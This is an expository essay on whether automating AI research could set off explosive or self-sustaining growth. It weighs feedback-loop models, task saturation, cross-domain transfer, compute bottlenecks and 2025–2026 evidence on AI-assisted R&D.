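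In an invented example with two sectors, software and chips, a 1 percent advance in either speeds up progress in that sector by 0.7 percent and in the other by 0.4 percent. Neither sector could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both advance by 1 percent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, and growth becomes explosive. With more sectors and unequal links, growth is explosive if the dominant eigenvalue of the table of elasticities, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, exceeds 1.

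Money creates further loops. Better AI can earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. When Cunningham and colleagues apply the general condition to AI with these economic loops, the result simplifies to

$$\frac{F + P}{\beta} + Q > 1.$$

$F$ is the core loop, $ab$. $P$ is the feedback from extra revenue that buys computing power for research, and $Q$ is the feedback from extra revenue that buys computing power and data for training. The formula assumes that $\beta$ is above zero, that $Q$ alone is less than 1, and that these inputs grow one for one with output.

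With $\beta$ at 0.7 and $F$ at 0.4, as before, the core loop contributes 0.57. If $P$ is 0.1 and $Q$ is 0.2, the total is 0.91 and growth isn't explosive. Raising $Q$ to 0.3 brings the total to 1.01, just enough for explosive growth. A medical model can therefore help the next research model if its revenue pays for chips. But once the medical model saturates, further rounds of fine-tuning bring in little extra revenue, and this contribution fades unless customers want many more copies.

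Under this condition, $\beta$ is the threshold to exceed, and past evidence puts it above zero. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required increasing research effort. Estimates for software and AI algorithms likewise imply that past progress didn't sustain its own acceleration without extra feedback loops. These estimates mostly describe research by people, so they are better evidence of how quickly ideas get harder to find than of how strong the loops added by automation would be.

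Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that automation can make those loops strong enough. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, they fully automated software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. The simulation reached a singularity, where the model's equations give infinite output, within six years. Bottlenecks didn't change this outcome if automation spread to new tasks fast enough, but the researchers assume a supply of newly automated tasks and don't explain where they come from. They also make the large assumption that software research is fully automated at the start of the six years.

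Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 percent for software improvements, 65 percent for better chip technology, and 80 percent for building more chips. The paper draws on mathematical work by two of the same researchers, but these odds are judgments rather than measurements. Their order is still interesting because the loop with the best odds relies on producing more chips and doesn't need an endless supply of better designs.

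Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions another assumption of standard models, that every doubling of the number of researchers is equally useful. This assumption keeps $\lambda$ constant even for billions of AI researchers. But additional researchers help only if there are useful tasks they can do in parallel. If $\lambda$ falls below $\beta$ as the number of AI researchers grows, software progress starts to slow again. The article still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but argues that the usual evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

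### How long each loop takes

The equation with a negative $\beta$ reaches infinity only because it treats feedback as instantaneous. Real improvements come in steps, since someone has to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a step the generation time and proves that whether a singularity is possible depends on it. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite.

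Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example of how shrinking steps change this. Suppose computers double in speed after two years, and AI running on them does the research for the next doubling. That doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the computers have doubled infinitely many times.

If no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory has to make the new chips, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Every later one takes a month. From then on, speed grows exponentially, by about 4,000-fold a year, but never reaches a singularity.

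Growth in steps of fixed length can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If each step adds the square of the current level, a level of 2 becomes 6, then 42, then 1,806. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that an explosion is more likely to take this form than to be a singularity, because generation times are unlikely to shrink to zero.

Generation times differ enormously between loops. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, better pretraining takes months, a round of fine-tuning by agents takes hours or days, and an agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they probably saturate quickly if nothing else improves.

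Once a fast improvement loop saturates, a slower one limits the rate of growth. Suppose fine-tuning exhausts a base model's potential in one week, and the next base model takes another 26 weeks. Cutting the week of fine-tuning to a day shortens the full cycle from 27 weeks to just over 26, or by about 3 percent. Halving the base model's development time would shorten the cycle by almost half. Burtsev derives a similar limit. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 2 and each development cycle takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement can at most double every six months, however much computing power goes into research.

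Some measures can make progress on a saturating task look explosive. If a medical model's error rate falls to zero, the average number of cases between mistakes becomes infinite, but its score only reaches 100 percent and the task's value reaches its fixed limit, $v$. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that a widely used measure of AI progress, the length of task an AI can complete, could mislead in the same way.

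### When saturation stops growth and when it doesn't

The ceiling $v$ combines how well a system does a task with how often it does the task. Fine-tuning saturates only the first. A medical model that can't get any better at reading scans can still read twice as many if a hospital runs twice as many copies and has enough patients.

In Trammell and Korinek's review, building more machines is the more dependable source of rapid growth. Suppose machines can do all the work in an economy, including making copies of themselves, and their number grows by 30 percent a year after wear and consumption. Their number then doubles about every 2.6 years, even if the machines never improve. Automating research alone might not produce such an acceleration.

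Copying runs into limits too, because land and other natural resources don't multiply with the machines. Trammell and Korinek's equations imply that if land earned 5 percent of all income in a fully automated economy, output would grow 20 times as fast as technology. If technology grew 1 percent a year, output would grow 20 percent a year. If technology stopped improving, output would eventually level off, though possibly far above where it is today.

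Saturation on every task therefore stops growth when the set of tasks, the ceiling on each task and the amount of each task are all fixed. Relaxing one of these conditions changes the outcome:

| What happens while each task saturates | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|
| Tasks, ceilings and amounts all stay fixed | Stops |
| The same number of equally valuable tasks opens each year | Continues, but the percentage rate falls towards zero |
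| New tasks open in proportion to existing ones | Continues at a steady percentage |
| New tasks keep opening, but all output depends on one task that can neither improve nor expand | Stops |
| The amount of every task grows as machines build more machines | Continues until something that can't multiply becomes scarce |
| Improvements open new tasks or raise ceilings, and their feedback outweighs diminishing returns | Accelerates until a ceiling or a minimum loop time intervenes |

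In the last case, research has to keep getting better at producing improvements. If the research model saturates as well, research stays faster but doesn't keep accelerating. Suppose the model makes research ten times as fast and then stops improving. In the earlier table with $\beta$ at 0.5, technology reaches a level of 4 after 20 years. With the faster research, it gets there in two years, but its percentage growth rate has still halved by then.

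## Can new tasks and better base models keep growth going?

Growth can continue after individual fields saturate if developers keep moving into new ones, if training in one field helps in others, or if better base models raise the starting point in every field. How much growth each can add depends largely on the resources it takes. AI research is a special case because an AI that does it well could reduce the resources needed to improve AI in all the other fields.

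### What a new field costs

Pretraining on the public web gives a model some knowledge of almost every subject, but making it reliable in one more field still takes a lot of manual work. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes that, for a niche in healthcare or finance, researchers find or generate large amounts of data, remove poor text and duplicates, and paraphrase some of the rest. Teaching a model to use a web browser can take even more work, because developers have to build many simulated environments where it can practice a narrow set of tasks. Ng contrasts this with people, who can handle a far wider range of tasks after reading and practicing far less.

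Ng gives no costs, and Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any public estimates of what AI companies spend on data, but a rough calculation shows the possible scale. Wang and colleagues' medical training used 81,293 questions with known answers, plus 5,000 separate ones to find the model's weaknesses. If a new field had no such questions, and a specialist earning $150 an hour needed half an hour to write and check each one, the 5,000 would cost $375,000 and all 86,293 about $6.5 million. The whole Athanor campaign, which relied on public data, cost about $11,800. For a small model, expert time could therefore cost hundreds of times as much as the training.

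High costs alone don't stop growth. Suppose each field costs $5 million to open and then earns $2 million a year. A company with 100 fields earns $200 million a year, and to grow by 10 percent it needs ten new fields, which cost a quarter of its annual revenue. With 10,000 fields, the same growth rate still costs a quarter of its revenue. Growth becomes more expensive if later fields earn less. If new ones earn only $1 million each, the company with 100 fields needs 20 of them to grow by 10 percent, which cost half its revenue. Companies have good reason to open the most profitable fields first, so growth probably requires the cost of opening a field to fall as well.

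AI could help lower that cost. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, but that companies could keep expanding the supply of data for later training and automate some of the work. AI systems might also help design practice environments. But AI-written questions still need reliable answers, which MedZERO lacked. Automation will probably cut costs most in fields like coding, where a program can check the result, and least where checking requires a specialist or a clinical trial.

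### Does training in one field help in others?

If gains in one field carried over reliably to others, fewer fields would need their own data. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most models that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other fields. Because these models differed in many ways, the team also trained versions of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. The gains carried over well when the team used reinforcement learning, but the model often lost general abilities when they used supervised fine-tuning.

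The medical results described earlier are also mixed. Absolute Zero improved a small model's health scores without using medical questions, probably in large part by teaching it to give usable answers. But repeated training on school mathematics with an older method lowered another model's MedQA score.

A second 2025 experiment suggests that transfer depends on the model's pretraining data. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues collected about 92,000 problems with checkable answers from six fields. Training on other fields easily improved the model's results in mathematics, coding and science, which are common in pretraining data. To improve much at logic, simulation or questions about tables, the model had to train on problems from that same field.

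This makes new fields a less promising source of growth. Fields that developers have not yet worked on are more likely to be rare in pretraining data, and rare fields seem to benefit least from transfer. Medicine may fall in between, because general models have often been trained on published medical research but on few hospital records.

Transfer also reduces how much later training can add. Suppose training on mathematics lifts a medical model from 60 to 70 percent, and its ceiling is 88 percent. Medical training can then add at most 18 points instead of 28. The developer reaches the same ceiling sooner and more cheaply.

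### New tests and better base models

Better base models can raise that ceiling, and they have the strongest record of ending plateaus. The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 gives a model unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

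The 30-point difference came from the adapted setup, so the perfect score doesn't measure the base model alone. Without that setup, leading models still went from almost zero to 70 percent in eight months. With it, the test can no longer show further improvement because the score is already perfect.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* gives a reason not to assume equally fast progress everywhere. AI companies treat popular tests as training goals, so a steep rise in scores partly shows how quickly they can improve at something they choose to work on. One example is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many disciplines. The best score in the exam's original paper, from early 2025, was 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. This rise is encouraging for any field with a good test, but weaker evidence about work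 that nobody has turned into a test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests on one scale, so it can keep rising after individual tests saturate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the most recent two years as in the two years before, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. That was around the time reasoning models appeared and companies turned more to reinforcement learning, so new methods seem to have sped up progress while older tests were saturating.

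These gains required rapidly growing inputs. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, one more ECI unit takes about 17 percent more effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), so ten units take almost five times as much. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and algorithmic efficiency has grown threefold a year, according to one widely used estimate. Together, these rates would add about 17 units a year. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the gain would fall to about seven units a year.

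Algorithms might not keep that pace on a fixed stock of computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising $A$ alone to 100 leaves capability at 100, but raising both to 100 increases it to 10,000. Real algorithms depend less on scale than this, but Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that recent advances have helped large training runs much more than small ones.

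The final training run is also only a small part of the computing needed to produce a better base model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

### AI research as a special field

If AI could run those experiments well, it could find better base models, cheaper ways to make data and training methods that transfer. Toner, Beers and colleagues write in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers see AI's growing use in research as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing tools.

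Cunningham and colleagues try to put a number on the difference. They ask how much one ECI unit would have to raise research productivity for progress to keep speeding up without more outside inputs. The reasoning follows the feedback loop around once:

1. A lasting 1 percent increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 percent more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues infer this from the past, when research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grew roughly threefold a year.
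2. Making algorithms 1 percent more efficient raises the ECI by about 0.065 units.
3. To sustain acceleration, those 0.065 units must raise research effort by more than 1 percent. That works out at about 15 percent for a full unit.

Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one unit higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

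The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when estimates of AI's benefit to engineers were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 units, a fourfold gain is

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09,$$

or about 9 percent per unit. Reaching 15 percent per unit would have taken a gain of about ninefold.

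The 15 percent threshold is much less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress, and substituting them into the same formula gives very different results:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per ECI unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 18% |
| **3-fold (used in the calibration)** | **3-fold** | **15%** |
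| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 32% |

The threshold drops below 9 percent with the tenfold estimate, which covers all of AI development and not only pretraining. Faster growth in research effort raises the threshold, as the last row shows. That row is hypothetical, but effort may well be growing faster than threefold now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

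The 9 percent figure is also doubtful, and probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that Anthropic never made clear what it meant by the figure and published almost nothing about the survey. Technical workers in a survey by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 units, those gains would be only 2 to 4 percent per unit.

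An average can also hide a recent rise. If AI had added nothing over the first eight units and the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight, the recent figure would be 19 percent, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising but don't estimate how fast. As one piece of evidence, they cite Anthropic's comparison of its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time.

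### From faster coding to faster progress

Surveys of engineers mostly measure how much faster they work, which can differ greatly from how much more they achieve. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads didn't keep pace either. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

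If research responded to faster coding as weakly as software releases did, a fourfold speed-up in coding would make research only about 1.4 times as productive, or about 2 percent per ECI unit. Releases are a poor stand-in for research results, so the calculation mainly shows how much depends on the steps after the code is written.

In the wider economy, the effect has been harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. A medical or legal model that keeps improving can therefore take years to generate much of the revenue that would pay for work on the next field.

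Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the lab's AI research and development, though some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. According to an October article by the news site Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

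AI may have contributed even though the rate was steady. If ideas are getting harder to find, its help may have kept progress from slowing. But self-sustaining acceleration would eventually have to appear in an index like this one, and none had appeared by October.

The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic in November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. But four days earlier, *Deepmind* (Schock, 2026) had summarized a company podcast in which he described it as still some way off. Agents were already planning and evaluating some of the experiments for the next Gemini model.

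These remarks may use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the researchers behind the calibration, note that some people apply the term to any feedback from a model to its successors. Others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Agents that run experiments clearly fit the loose definition. Faster releases don't show that the strict one is met, because a company can release models more often without making more progress each year.

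There is still little independent evidence on full automation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives "No" as the early answer from a new test called InnovationEval. Cunningham and colleagues describe more uneven results from the companies' own tests, where models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem but solve few complex debugging problems.

### Explosion, friction or overlapping curves

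The calibration describes research that people and AI do together. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, covers what happens once AI can do all of the research. In that case, the feedback described earlier speeds up progress if each doubling of the number of AI researchers more than doubles software efficiency.

Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. The training efficiency of language models is estimated to double about every eight months, not counting improvements from fine-tuning, prompting and the software around a model. The cost of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain some of that. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months. They also argue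 that efficiency estimates leave out much of the progress, since new abilities have added more to AI's usefulness than doing old tasks with less computing.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the same kind of ratio and get about 1, which is on the boundary. The estimates differ partly because Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of human researchers, while Cunningham and colleagues also include the computing power used for experiments. If progress depended on growth in that computing power, counting only people makes each researcher look more productive than they would be with a fixed number of chips.

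*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* makes the objection more exact. It uses a formula in which research labor $L$ and computing power $K$ can only partly replace each other. With equal weights and both inputs set to 1 today, the pace of progress is

$$(0.5K^{-0.2} + 0.5L^{-0.2})^{-5}.$$

Ten times as much labor on the same computers makes progress about 2.8 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it about 10 times as fast. Even unlimited labor can't make it more than 32 times as fast. Progress could still be dramatic below that limit. At 30 times the present pace, a year's worth would take about 12 days. The limit depends heavily on how well labor can replace computing power in AI research, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

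Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. This works if small experiments predict results in large models. If the most valuable ideas help only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest they might, researchers need a lot of compute to test them, and the reply is much weaker.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expects what a 2026 essay calls "Lossy self-improvement". On this view, AI helps to build better AI, but part of each gain is lost on the way to the next. The 9 percent estimate gives an idea of the size of the loss. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 ECI units, which raises research effort by about 0.6 percent. That leads to a further improvement of 0.6 percent, then one of about 0.35 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 percent. AI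 therefore more than doubles the effect of each discovery, but the further improvements shrink toward zero unless people or new computers bring about another discovery.

The main weakness of this position is that the losses may shrink. If they fell to 15 percent per unit, the chain would no longer die out, and AI's growing skill at choosing research directions could remove one of the largest sources of friction. Whitfill and Cunningham don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Forecasters in an August 2025 METR study were more cautious. The median expert put the chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029 at 20 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 8 percent.

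Progress could also continue steadily without an explosion. Each method of improvement follows an S-curve, but new methods take off as old ones level off. Suppose every method eventually makes AI ten times as efficient and a new one begins every two years. Efficiency then grows about 3.2-fold a year on average, close to the threefold estimate in the calibration, even though each method saturates. Ng expects something like this, with piecemeal improvements and a limited amount of transfer keeping progress rapid even without breakthroughs.

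The average rate holds only if new methods keep arriving as often and remain as powerful. If the gap between them grew to four years, efficiency would rise only 1.8-fold a year. In other kinds of software, new methods have sometimes failed to arrive. In an analysis that Eth and Davidson cite, about a quarter of the classes of algorithms studied doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average on very large problems, and another quarter took one to three years. Nearly half had hardly improved in several decades.

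Overlapping curves can also produce a temporary burst. If AI becomes useful for debugging, data cleaning and running experiments at about the same time, the steep parts of those curves coincide, and progress speeds up until they flatten. During such a burst, it would be hard to tell whether a lasting acceleration had begun. The steady progress of the past is no clearer a guide, because companies achieved it by supplying about three times as much research effort each year.
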